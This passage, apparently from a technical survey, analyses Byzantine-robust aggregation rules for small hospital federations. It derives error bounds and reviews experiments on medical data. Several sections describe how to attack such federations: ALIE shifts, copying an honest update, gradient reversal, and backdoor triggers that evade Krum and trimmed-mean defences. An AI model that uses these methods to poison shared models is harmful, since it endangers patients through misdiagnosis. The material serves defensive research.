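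In the smallest federations, several of these rules become identical. With four participants and one attacker, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the middle two, which gives the median. Malkani found the two rules identical in all 500 training runs he checked. The same happens whenever f attackers are among 2f + 1 or 2f + 2 participants, so also with three participants and one attacker, or with five or six participants and two attackers.

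With three participants, the later version of Krum uses one neighbour, so the two hospitals whose updates are closest to each other always tie for the lowest score, and the coordinator's tie-breaking rule decides between them. An attacker who exactly copies one honest hospital's update can make Krum select that update every round, so the other honest hospital contributes nothing.

All these conditions apply to the participants that report in a given round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) makes this point specifically for Krum. Five hospitals are the minimum needed to satisfy the 2017 condition for one attacker, so the condition fails if one hospital's server is down.

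### What the proofs guarantee for five hospitals

A rule that meets its count condition may still have a large κ. The table gives the best published upper bounds on κ for five participants and one attacker, where no rule can have a κ below 1/3. The last column gives results from specific cases worked out by hand.

| Rule | Published upper bound on κ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | exactly 1/3 |
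| Multi-Krum, averaging four | 4.4 | at least 1.3 |
| Median | 7.1 | exactly 1 |
| Geometric median | 7.1 | at least 1 |
| Krum, later version | 7.8 | at least 1 |
| Mixing, then Krum | 17.5 | at least 1/3 |
| Centered clipping, fixed radius | none | no finite value |

The bounds for the trimmed mean and the two medians come from *Fixing by Mixing*, and those for Krum and Multi-Krum from Bareilles and colleagues. For the trimmed mean, for instance, the formula is

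κ ≤ 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)),

which for n = 5 and f = 1 is 2 · 4/3, or about 2.7. For Krum it is (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f), or about 7.8. Taken at face value, this would allow Krum to miss the honest average by 2.8 times the typical distance between an honest update and that average.

For the trimmed mean, a short argument gives the exact value:

1. Raising any one input never lowers the trimmed mean. The attackers therefore push it highest when all f of them send enormous values.
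2. The coordinator then drops those f values along with the f lowest honest ones. The result is the average of the n − 2f highest honest values.
3. These make up a fraction p = (n − 2f)/(n − f) of all honest values. If their average is D above the honest average, the remaining honest values must average pD/(1 − p) below it. Those two gaps alone produce a spread of at least D²p/(1 − p).
4. So D² is at most (1 − p)/p times the spread, and (1 − p)/p equals f/(n − 2f).

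The same argument works in reverse for pushing downwards, and summing over the parameters extends the result from single numbers to whole updates. The trimmed mean's κ is therefore f/(n − 2f), the lowest value any rule can have, whenever n is above 2f. For five hospitals with one attacker, the published bound is eight times too high because its proof uses several loose inequalities.

Similar reasoning gives the median a κ of exactly 1 in this case. The worst situation is when two honest hospitals send 0, the other two send 1, and the attacker sends 0. The median is 0, the honest average is 1/2, and both the squared error and the spread are 1/4. Krum and the geometric median also return 0 here, so their κ is at least 1.

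Bareilles and colleagues constructed a different input on which Multi-Krum does badly. Four honest hospitals send −1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attacker sends a value just below 1. Multi-Krum drops the honest −1 because it is slightly further from the zeros than the attacker's value is. It then returns almost 1/4, whereas the honest average is −1/4. The squared error is about 1/4 and the spread of the honest values is 3/16, a ratio of about 1.3.

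Using the exact κ for the trimmed mean also changes whether five hospitals appear to gain from federating under attack. With the published κ of 2.7, the training theorem's limit of 4κG² is 10.7G², far above the 3G² for a hospital that trains alone, so joining looks like a mistake. With the exact κ, the trimmed mean's limit is 1.3G², the same as for the best possible rule. Under the published formula, the trimmed mean would need at least eight members for its limit to be lower than that for training alone.

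Mixing shows most clearly how little a theorem designed for large federations may certify in a small one. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that adding it to a rule with coefficient κ gives a new coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

When attackers are a tiny fraction of the participants, the factor in front of the bound for mixing is small. With 100 participants and one attacker, mixing lowers the bound for Krum from 5.9 to about 0.56. With five participants, the factor is 2, and mixing raises the bound from 7.8 to 17.5. In every federation of up to ten members, the published bound for any of these rules is worse with mixing than without it. Chen and colleagues derive a version of the mixing bound for cases where the true number of attackers may be lower than the assumed number. When the two numbers are equal, this version gives a bound of 28 for the five hospitals.

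Yet in the example, mixing recovered the honest average exactly. A loose upper bound means only that nobody has proved the rule to be good in that case, not that anyone has seen it fail. An example in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) shows that centered clipping has no finite κ. If the reference point is 1.0, the radius is 0.5, four honest hospitals send exactly 1.0 and the fifth sends 1.25, the coordinator clips nothing and returns 1.05. The honest spread is zero, so any error rules out a finite κ. But the error here is only 0.05, and even if the fifth hospital sends a million, repeated steps from that reference point can raise the error to at most 0.125.

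The experiments in *Fixing by Mixing* show the same gap between proven bounds and measured accuracy. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 participants, four of them malicious, under five kinds of attack and with very different data at each participant. Krum's accuracy under the worst attack was 10%, no better than guessing. Mixing raised it to 70%, although it also raised the proven bound on κ for that setting from 8.4 to 23. Mixing improved the trimmed mean's accuracy from 27% to 79%, even though no rule has a lower κ than the trimmed mean. κ limits the error on any possible set of updates, and the attacks in a given training run may cause much less error than the worst case.

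## How do differences between institutions lower the limit?

As the lower bound on κ showed, a rule has to treat an unusual honest hospital as a possible attacker. If three general hospitals send 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for some parameter and a fourth sends 4, the fourth may be a cancer centre whose patients need a different model, or an attacker may have made up the number. On real hospital data, Malkani found that most robust rules reduced the influence of the honest site whose updates were furthest from the others'.

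A consortium therefore has to assume some limit on how much its honest members differ. Without one, attackers can send anything and pretend it comes from unusual data, according to *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (2023).

### Two kinds of difference

The training theorem quoted earlier uses the simplest such limit, G², which is the largest spread the honest gradients reach. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues show that this spread may have no maximum, even for a very simple model. For example, suppose two honest hospitals have one record each and train a model that predicts an outcome y as w times a measurement x, with half the squared error as the loss.

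- The first hospital's record is x = 1, y = 0, so its gradient is w.
- The second hospital's record is x = 0, y = 1. The prediction is zero whatever w is, so its gradient is always 0.

The average gradient is w/2 and the spread is w²/4. The spread is 25 when w is 10 and 250,000 when w is 1,000, so no fixed G² bounds it for every model.

Allouah and colleagues instead let the spread grow with the average gradient. Honest participants satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every model w,

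(1/|H|) · Σ ‖gᵢ(w) − ḡ(w)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ(w)‖², summing over every i in H.

Here H is the set of honest participants, gᵢ(w) is participant i's gradient at w, and ḡ(w) is the average of the honest gradients. In the example, the squared average gradient is also w²/4, so G = 0 and B = 1 are enough.

G measures the disagreement that remains at the end of training. The average gradient is zero at the best model for the honest group, so only G² is left on the right-hand side. B measures disagreement that is proportional to the average gradient and so shrinks as training approaches that model. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes G as the gap between the participants' best models and the group's, and B as a difference in the scale of their gradients.

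For linear regression, *Client Selection in Federated Learning with Data Heterogeneity and Network Latencies* (2025) traces quantities similar to B and G to the data. The one similar to B comes from differences in the features, for example when patients' ages vary widely at one hospital and hardly at all at another. The one similar to G comes mainly from differences in the best models, for example when the same blood pressure means a different risk in two populations.

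If G is zero, all honest hospitals can agree on one best model. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* that an attacker who pulls the model elsewhere then stands out, if each hospital's own data determine a single best model.

### The theorem and its proof

Allouah and colleagues call a training procedure resilient if, whatever the attackers do, the final model's average loss on the honest data is within ε of the lowest possible. They prove that this requires

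f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/8μ) · fG² / (n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ is the minimum curvature of the honest participants' average loss. If B is zero, the limit on attackers is the familiar one half. If B² is 2, it is a quarter.

The proof again uses two situations that the coordinator cannot tell apart. With four hospitals, one attacker and a single parameter w, it goes like this:

1. Hospital A's loss is (α/2)(w − z)², which is lowest at w = z. Hospital D's loss is (α/2)w², which is lowest at w = 0. Hospitals B and C both have the loss w²/(2K), where K is large. Their losses are also lowest at 0 but are so flat that they hardly matter.
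2. If D is the attacker, the best model for A, B and C is close to z. If A is the attacker, the best model for the other three is 0.
3. The coordinator receives the same information in both cases, so in one of them its model is off by about z/2 or more.
4. Allouah and colleagues let z² grow in proportion to K and ask how large K can be before the honest hospitals violate the (G, B) condition. If f/n is at least 1/(2 + B²), K can be as large as they like, and so can the error. If f/n is smaller, K has a ceiling, and a value within that ceiling gives the lower bound on ε.

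The number 2 + B² is easiest to understand when the losses at B and C are completely flat. If D is the attacker, the honest gradients are then g, 0 and 0. The square of their average is g²/9, and their spread is twice that, 2g²/9. A B² of 2 therefore allows two of the three honest hospitals to have no information about a parameter, which leaves a tie between the remaining honest hospital and the attacker.

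Suppose only one of four hospitals treats a certain rare disease. A single attacker can claim to treat it too, and the other two hospitals have no cases they could use to tell which of the two is right. In general, the theorem's limit is the point at which the assumption allows as few as f of the honest participants to be informed.

The theorem concerns the worst problem with a given G and B, so a federation beyond the limit has no guarantee, but its training may still succeed. For example, Allouah and colleagues trained a linear regression with three attackers and seven honest participants, each holding a single data point. Training succeeded under all four attacks they tried.

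### Federations of three to ten

Solving the condition for B² gives B² < n/f − 2. The table shows this upper bound. A dash means that no rule works, even if B is zero.

| Participants n | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 3 | 1/2 | – | – |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | – | – |
| 7 | 5 | 3/2 | 1/3 | – |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 2/3 | – |
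| 9 | 7 | 5/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 4/3 | 1/2 |

Four participants can tolerate one attacker only if B² is below 2. Six participants can tolerate one attacker if B² is below 4, but two attackers only if B² is below 1. The error also rises steeply near the limit. For four participants and one attacker, the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) is 1/2 when B is zero, 1 when B² is 1, and 10 when B² is 1.9.

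For convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one, Allouah and colleagues give 2L/μ − 1 as a value of B² that is always large enough. L is the sharpest curvature of any honest participant's loss and cannot be smaller than μ, so the formula never gives less than 1. It therefore cannot certify any case in the table with an entry of 1 or below, including three participants with one attacker, and five or six with two.

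The true B² may be much smaller. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) derives B² for linear regression instead of assuming it. If the features vary in the same way at every honest participant, B² falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of fresh records each participant uses per round. Using more records does not remove G, because G includes the real differences between the participants' best models.

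The result is encouraging for large hospitals with similar patients. It helps less with the FLamby heart-disease data, where the smallest hospital has only 30 training records. It also does not cover hospitals whose features vary in different ways, which Ogier du Terrail and colleagues say often happens because hospitals use different measuring equipment or have different patient populations.

### Which rules reach the limit

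*Robust Distributed Learning* also proves a guarantee for training in which each honest participant computes its gradient on all its records every round. The coordinator's rule has a squared error of at most κ(G² + B²‖ḡ‖²). With a suitable step size, the honest loss falls in any round where the squared error is less than ‖ḡ‖². If κB² is below 1, progress is therefore certain as long as ‖ḡ‖² is above

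κG² / (1 − κB²),

and over many rounds the average of ‖ḡ‖² ends up no higher than this. If κB² is 1 or more, the argument guarantees nothing. Even below 1, the guaranteed speed of training falls by the factor 1 − κB², and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether that slowdown is avoidable.

With the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 is the same as f/n < 1/(2 + B²), so the limit is exact. In 2023 Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with that κ, but the trimmed mean has it, by the argument in the previous section. For five hospitals and one attacker, the trimmed mean has a guarantee whenever B² is below 3. The median's κ is 1, so it has a guarantee only when B² is below 1.

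This theorem also makes federated training compare better with training alone. When B is zero, its bound is κG², a quarter of the 4κG² in *Fixing by Mixing*. With one attacker among four hospitals, the trimmed mean's bound is G²/2, compared with 2G² for a hospital that trains alone. With one attacker among three, both bounds are G². For any B where the bounds exist, they are equal when honest participants outnumber attackers by one, and the federation's bound is smaller in every other case.

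### Tests with one digit per participant

Allouah and colleagues looked for the lower limit in an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ten honest participants each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine attackers sent gradients with the sign reversed. The coordinator applied nearest-neighbour mixing and then the trimmed mean, Krum, the median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed to converge once attackers made up more than a quarter of the participants. If the theorem's limit caused these failures, B² was about 2.

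This split is more extreme than a hospital consortium is likely to see. Only one honest participant has examples of the digit 7, so a rule that discards its gradient keeps the model from learning that digit. On the other hand, the test used only one simple attack.

*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* tests five attacks on ten honest participants with extremely different MNIST data and reports the accuracy under the worst attack. One attacker among eleven participants reduced accuracy to about 15% for both the trimmed mean and the geometric median, each used with mixing. When the coordinator shortened the longest gradients by the paper's adaptive method before aggregating them, accuracy stayed above 85% with one or two attackers. With three, the trimmed mean still reached almost 70%.

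### How clipping can raise the limit

The same paper explains why clipping can exceed a limit that holds for every rule. In the proof, the error is unlimited only because z can be arbitrarily far away. But if hospital A's best model is very far from the starting model, A's gradient at the start is very large. Assuming a bound on the honest gradients at the start therefore rules out the worst cases. Under that assumption, adaptive clipping raises the limit from 1/(2 + B²) to 1/2. The clipped result is never longer than the longest honest gradient, so attackers cannot push the model arbitrarily far in a fixed number of rounds.

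A finite error may still be large. The paper also proves that clipping can reduce the error below the theorem's lower bound, but only when the fraction of attackers is just under 1/(2 + B²). For four hospitals and one attacker, the constants in the proof require B² to be between about 1.997 and 2, so the practical case for clipping in a small federation depends on the experiments.

Ruan and colleagues extended the theory to participants that compute each gradient on a small random batch of records, as most real training does. The random noise makes honest gradients differ more and adds to the final error. If each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum, the noise no longer adds to the error that remains after long training, but the part due to G and B stays. They prove that no better bound is possible from κ alone by constructing, for any κ with κB²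 below 1, a rule and a problem with an error of the order of κG²/(1 − κB²). In their MNIST tests with 17 participants whose data differed strongly, the robust rules did worse than plain averaging even when nobody attacked.

### Can a consortium measure B?

Researchers can measure these differences when everyone is honest. *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) measured a related quantity on real and artificial data without attackers, and found that training converged better when that quantity was smaller. To estimate G and B for the digit data, Allouah and colleagues found the best model in a run without attackers, then compared the honest gradients at 101 points on a straight line from a distant model to the best one.

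Allouah and colleagues' procedure does not help a consortium decide whether it is within the limit. It covers only models along one line, while the definition covers every model. The pair of G and B is also not unique, because a larger B can allow a smaller G. They chose the pair that gave the lowest error bound and searched only values of B² up to the limit itself, (n − 2f)/f, so the search could not have returned a B² beyond it.

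In a live federation, false reports can raise or lower the estimate of B². Suppose three honest hospitals have gradients of 1, 1 and 4. Their average is 2 and their spread is 2, so with G = 0 the required B² is 2/4, or 0.5. If a fourth hospital falsely reports 4, a coordinator that uses all four values gets 0.36. If it reports −2, the coordinator gets 4.5, more than twice the limit for four participants.

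A small federation can do better by checking every group of n − f participants, of which there are only four here. One of these groups is the honest one, so a single pair of G and B that fits every group in every round also fits the honest group, which is all the upper-bound theorem requires. An attacker cannot make this check pass falsely, but can easily make it fail. With the −2 in the example, the group 1, 1 and −2 has an average of zero and a spread of 2, so G² must be at least 2 whatever B is. An honest hospital with very unusual patients could cause the same failure. The consortium also needs to know f to run the check, and it gets the result only after training, too late to help choose how many attackers to guard against.

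## What damage is possible below the limit?

When a federation meets all the conditions so far, its guarantee limits how far the combined update can be from the honest average. That limit grows with the variance of the honest updates, so an attacker can still shift the result when those updates differ. In the five-hospital example, the honest updates 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 have a variance of 0.065 and a standard deviation of about 0.255. The trimmed mean has a κ of 1/3, so its result can be off by at most √(0.065/3), or about 0.15. With the false update of 0.6, the trimmed mean returned 0.97, which is close to that limit at about 0.13 below the honest average of 1.1.

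An error of 0.13 does little harm in one round, but an attacker can push in the same direction every round. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that this bias is hard to detect in any single round and accumulates over time. The training theorem covers repeated pushes. With the trimmed mean, five hospitals, one attacker and B = 0, the squared average gradient ends up at G²/3 or less. But this bound applies to the honest hospitals' average loss, and an attacker may target one hospital's patients or one kind of image.

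### Small shifts in every parameter

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced an attack that researchers usually call ALIE. For each parameter, the attackers send the average shifted by z standard deviations. No single value looks unusual, but a model has many parameters, and the shifts all serve the same purpose.

In one of their tests, 51 participants trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and a fifth of the participants were malicious. A shift of one standard deviation cut accuracy by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean. Plain averaging lost only 28%, because it diluted the shift with the honest updates. (It remains useless against an attacker who sends something enormous.)

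The same thing happens with five hospitals. Shifting by one standard deviation means sending 0.845, and shifting by zero means sending the honest average, 1.1.

| Rule | Shift of zero | Shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| Krum with two neighbours | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging four | 1.00 | 0.94 |

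Krum does worst because 0.845 lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and so has the lowest score. The coordinator adopts the false update whole.

### Why the standard formula fails for four or six hospitals

Baruch and colleagues also gave a formula for the size of the shift. The attackers want their value to become the median, which takes a majority. If they are f in number, they need

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

honest participants whose own values lie even further from the average. (The brackets mean rounding down.) Assuming that the values follow a bell curve, the attackers choose the largest z that still leaves s of the n participants beyond it. This is the z for which a fraction (n − s)/n of the curve lies below z. With 24 attackers among 50 participants, s is 2, the fraction is 0.96 and z is 1.75.

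With one attacker, s is 2 for four hospitals and 3 for six, and the fraction is 1/2 in both cases. Half of a bell curve lies below its centre, so z is zero and the attacker simply sends the average. A benchmark that applies the formula unchanged to four or six hospitals will find that every rule survives, because it hasn't tested them against an attack. The extra 1.1 even helps the median, which would be 1.05 for the four honest hospitals alone.

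A lone attacker gets a shift of zero among any even number of participants, even 50, so small size is not quite the cause. Researchers who test large federations seldom notice this because they usually simulate many attackers. With an odd number of participants, a lone attacker's shift is positive but small, at 0.43 among three, 0.25 among five and 0.18 among seven.

Malkani noticed the problem, left the zero-shift runs out of his averages and added a version with a fixed shift of one standard deviation. On the heart-disease data, this version did most of its harm at the worst-served hospital. Another remedy is to search over shift sizes, as the library by González and colleagues does. Baruch and colleagues derived the formula for participants with similar data, so it is not an upper limit on what an attacker can do. According to *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*,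 ALIE becomes much more effective when the attacker adjusts it to the larger variance of dissimilar data, and then often does more damage than attacks designed for such data.

In a small federation, it is harder for an attacker to estimate how much honest updates vary. The attackers in the 2019 paper don't need to see other participants' updates, because they estimate the average and standard deviation from their own members' honest updates. A lone hospital has only one update, which isn't enough to estimate a standard deviation, so it must see the others' updates or guess how much they vary.

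### Pushing the model backwards

Another family of attacks targets the direction of the combined update. Training makes progress only if this update points broadly the same way as the honest average, meaning that the inner product of the two is positive. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) shows with a small example that a result can be close to the honest average and still point the wrong way. Three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the model moves backwards, although the median is only 0.2 away from the honest average.

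This attack works best late in training. As the model approaches its best state, the honest average shrinks towards zero, but the honest updates still differ from one another. Xie and colleagues worked out when attackers can reverse the median if honest participants outnumber them by one. In that case, the attackers can force the median down to the lowest honest value. Among h honest values with standard deviation σ, the lowest is always at least σ/√(h − 1) below the average. Once the average is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), the lowest honest value is negative, so the attackers can make the median negative too.

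The threshold is higher in a small federation, so the danger begins earlier. With one attacker among three hospitals, the threshold is σ. With two among five it is 0.71σ, and with 12 among 25, as in Xie and colleagues' test of the median, it is 0.29σ.

Krum is vulnerable to a weaker version of the attack, in which the attackers all send the same small update in the opposite direction. Because the copies are identical, they give each other low scores. The theory reveals little about hospitals here, because the proof requires many participants. If the false update is half as long as the honest average, the strength that Malkani uses, the theorem applies only with more than 52 honest participants.

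### Copying an honest participant

Karimireddy and colleagues devised an attack called mimic, in which every attacker sends a copy of the same honest participant's update. The copies contain no false values, and because they are identical to the original, no filter can remove them without also removing the original.

Copying does little harm when participants' data are alike, but when the data differ, it gives one participant's patients too much weight. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 25 participants, five of them attackers. When the participants held similar data, accuracy stayed above 90% under every rule. When the data differed, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum, 64% with the median and 79% with the geometric median, but was 92% with centered clipping and 93% with plain averaging.

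The copies worsen a weakness that these rules have even without attackers. In a run with 20 honest participants, no attackers and some digits much rarer than others, plain averaging reached 99% accuracy and the median reached 80%, because the model trained with the median learned only the common digits.

Copying is also enough to reach the lower bound on κ, since the attacker in that proof sends the same update as three honest hospitals. To copy deliberately, a hospital must know another's update, which the coordinator does not normally reveal. Something similar could happen by accident if two hospitals share a records system and submit mostly the same patients, because those patients would count twice.

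### Poisoned data compared with arbitrary updates

All these attacks assume that a participant can send any update. A participant that only corrupts its training data has fewer options, and it would be useful to know how much less harm it can do.

Poisoned data can raise the training error, meaning the loss on the honest hospitals' existing records, almost as much as arbitrary updates can. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that poisoned data alone can force an error of the order of (f/n)·G²/μ on any of the usual training methods, and that the trimmed mean, combined with momentum, keeps the error from arbitrary updates to the same order. A consortium therefore gives up little by defending against arbitrary updates, the worse threat, rather than only against poisoned data.

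The damage also depends on how the corrupt records are distributed. Suppose a fifth of all the records in a federation of five equal hospitals are corrupt. If one hospital holds all of them, the error grows with the differences between hospitals. If a fifth of each hospital's records are corrupt, the error depends only on the variation within each hospital. When hospitals differ a lot, corrupt records therefore do more damage concentrated in one hospital than spread evenly across all five.

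The answer changes when the model is used on new patients. *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies a model's stability, which is how much its loss on any given case can change if one honest training record is replaced and the training is repeated. This number also limits the average gap between the model's loss on its training records and on new ones.

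Attackers who poison their data add a term of order f/(n − f) to the instability. If they can send arbitrary updates, the upper bound on the added term is of order √(f/(n − 2f)).

| Participants | Attackers | Poisoned data | Arbitrary updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.41 |

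These figures leave out constants. Boudou and colleagues analyse a rule that averages the n − f gradients that agree best. Using the published κ for that rule raises the figure for arbitrary updates at five hospitals and one attacker from 0.58 to 1.33. That κ may be too high, as the published values for other rules are.

Poisoned data can do serious damage in the worst case. Without an attacker, four honest hospitals with 200 records each have an instability term of 1/800. A single poisoner adds 1/4, which is 200 times as much.

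Data poisoning differs from sending arbitrary updates because a hospital with poisoned data still runs the agreed software, so its gradient depends on the current model in the same regular way as an honest hospital's. A participant that sends arbitrary updates can see which way a changed record has moved the model and keep pushing in that direction. Boudou and colleagues simulated both attacks with 15 participants, of whom one to seven were malicious. The tailored updates caused clearly more instability than the worst poisoning attack, and the gap widened as the number of attackers grew.

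*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2026), the final version of the paper, proves that arbitrary updates are worse. An upper bound alone cannot show this, since the true figure might be lower. The proof does not contradict the 2024 result of Farhadkhani and colleagues, which concerns training error and assumes that participants draw fresh records in every round, whereas a hospital trains on the same records repeatedly. If a consortium could make its members prove that they had trained correctly, only the smaller term would apply.

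### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the answer an attacker wants when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. The model works normally on other inputs. Researchers measure a backdoor's success rate as the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer.

Robust aggregation is poorly suited to stopping backdoors. The honest hospitals have no images with the trigger, so nothing in their updates counteracts the hidden rule. A backdoor is an extreme case of the problem posed by a rare disease that only one hospital treats. The guarantees protect average accuracy on ordinary patients, which a backdoor need not change.

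Baruch and colleagues planted a backdoor in a digit classifier with 12 attackers among 51 participants, keeping every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the average. Under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to nearly every image containing the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. Under plain averaging, the backdoor worked 37% of the time.

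Newer defences have not solved the problem. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven defences with 20 participants and an attacker who sees every honest update. One malicious participant was enough to defeat Krum (97% attack success rate) and a limit on update length (90%). It took two to defeat a median of group averages, a close relative of bucketing, and four to defeat the most resistant defence. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 76% and 88%.

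Fenaux and colleagues explain this by the size of the attacker's deviation. Robust rules remove large deviations but let small ones through, while retraining the combined model on a few clean examples erases a faint backdoor but not a strong one. Fenaux and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. Three of the combinations, including Krum with retraining, kept the attack's success rate below 50% with up to eight attackers out of 20. The actual rates were between 14% and 36%, which would still be worrying in radiology, where a successful attack could produce a misdiagnosis of the attacker's choosing. The group-median defence still failed against two attackers after retraining.

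The clean examples were 4% of all the training data, slightly less than one participant's share. In the heart-disease federation, 4% would be about 19 patients.

*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes an attack that uses natural-looking features as triggers and keeps the false update close to the shared model to try to get past Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

Evidence on backdoor attacks in hospital-sized federations is missing. Malkani's four- and six-member federations faced no such attacks, and the other experiments used at least 20 participants. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, give a reason to expect small federations to be more exposed. Backdoors seem stronger when several attackers each plant a piece of the trigger than when one attacker plants it all, and they found that the extra attackers matter far more than the split. Going from one attacker to four or more raised the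 success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the model and data. In one setting, the success rate of a single attacker that sent four false updates was within 6.1 points of that of four attackers that sent one each.

The damage depends largely on what share of the updates reaching the coordinator are false. In the main experiments, four of 100 participants were malicious and ten took part in each round, so about 4% of updates were false on average. One dishonest hospital among five supplies 20% of the updates in every round.

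## What do tests on real hospital and bank data show?

Most of the experiments so far used handwritten digits or small photographs that researchers had divided among simulated participants. Real hospitals differ in less regular ways, and also in size. In the FLamby skin-lesion data, the largest centre has 28 times as many training images as the smallest. Malkani ran the most detailed test on data from separate medical institutions, using three of the FLamby datasets. There is much less evidence for banks, and none of the bank studies below trained on records from separate banks.

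### Three medical datasets and 54,214 training runs

Malkani compared eight rules: the plain average, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, centered clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan. Malkani tested each rule with equal weights and with data weights.

| Dataset | Participants and their shares of the training data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Cleveland 40.9%, Hungary 35.4%, VA (a US veterans' hospital) 17.5%, Switzerland 6.2% | logistic regression |
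| Breast cancer survival | Northeast 28.6%, West 18.9%, South 18.0%, Midwest 14.9%, Europe 14.9%, Canada 4.6% | linear survival model |
| Skin lesions | centres 0 to 5: 53.4%, 17.0%, 14.5%, 9.7%, 3.5%, 1.9% | linear layer on top of a fixed image network |

The divisions are real, although the breast-cancer participants are regions rather than hospitals. The federation itself was a simulation on public data.

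For heart disease, the score is the percentage of patients the model classifies correctly. For breast cancer, it is the percentage of comparable patient pairs the model ranks correctly by risk, so guessing gives 50%. For skin lesions, it is the average of the accuracies on eight lesion types, so guessing gives 12.5%.

Each participant played the attacker in turn, and then each pair did. Choosing attackers at random would have hidden how much the results depend on which hospital attacks. The attackers swapped labels, reversed their updates, sent random noise, sent the average honest update reversed and halved, or used ALIE, which shifts every parameter slightly. Most settings ran with 20 random seeds, for a total of 54,214 training runs. Malkani skipped another 30,130 planned runs because they had too few participants for the aggregation rule. Bulyan never ran because it needs at least seven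 participants.

### The price of a defence when nobody attacks

A coordinator cannot know whether every participant is honest, so it has to run the defence all the time. The table gives the scores when all participants are honest but the coordinator still guards against one attacker.

| Rule | Heart, equal weights | Heart, data weights | Breast cancer, equal | Breast cancer, data | Skin, equal | Skin, data |
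|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 74.3 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 49.6 | 54.8 |
| Median | 72.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 44.3 | 48.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 74.3 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 46.5 | 48.8 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 74.5 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 44.2 | 49.0 |
| Centered clipping | 73.4 | 74.7 | 81.9 | 82.5 | 49.4 | 54.6 |
| Multi-Krum | – | – | 81.2 | 81.8 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| Krum | – | – | 69.0 | 69.0 | 23.2 | 23.2 |

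Compared with the plain average, centered clipping barely lowers scores, and on the heart data it raises them. The median and geometric median lower scores by more than five points on skin lesions. Krum lowers them by 13 points on breast cancer and 26 on skin lesions.

Weighting each centre's update by the amount of data it holds improves nearly every score. Malkani suggests this is because larger centres send less noisy updates. Honest hospitals would therefore want to use these weights, although doing so later turns out to be dangerous.

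A higher overall score can also hide a worse result for one hospital. On the heart data, switching from the plain average to data weights raises the overall score by 3.4 points but lowers the worst-served hospital's score from 66.6% to 63.0%.

### Which hospitals a defence discounts

To see whose data the rules discount, Malkani measured each participant's relative influence, which is its actual share of the combined update divided by its share in a plain average with the same weights. A value of 1 means the defence leaves the participant's share unchanged, and 0 means it gives the participant no influence.

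Small hospitals lose influence on the heart data. Switzerland, with 30 training records, sends the most unusual updates, and the equal-weight rules cut its influence to between 0.49 and 0.66.

The opposite happens on the skin data. The largest centre is one of the more unusual participants, so its influence falls to 0.48 under the median and 0.43 under the geometric median, while the smallest centre's influence rises to about 1.6. Accuracy at the smallest centre increases from 76.6% under the plain average to 91.3% under the geometric median. This is a poor trade-off for the federation as a whole, because the rule down-weights more than half of the images.

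In the breast cancer data, the region with the least influence is the South under the median and the West under the geometric median. Under Krum, Canada has a relative influence of 4.4, which means Krum picks its update about 73% of the time, even though Canada has only 40 training patients.

An update's distance from the others explains these results better than the participant's size does. For the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centered clipping, participants whose updates were further from the combined update had less influence in all three datasets, though the correlation on the heart data rests on four hospitals. A consortium therefore cannot tell from record counts which members a defence will discount, and has to measure this in a trial run.

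### When one centre holds more than half of the data

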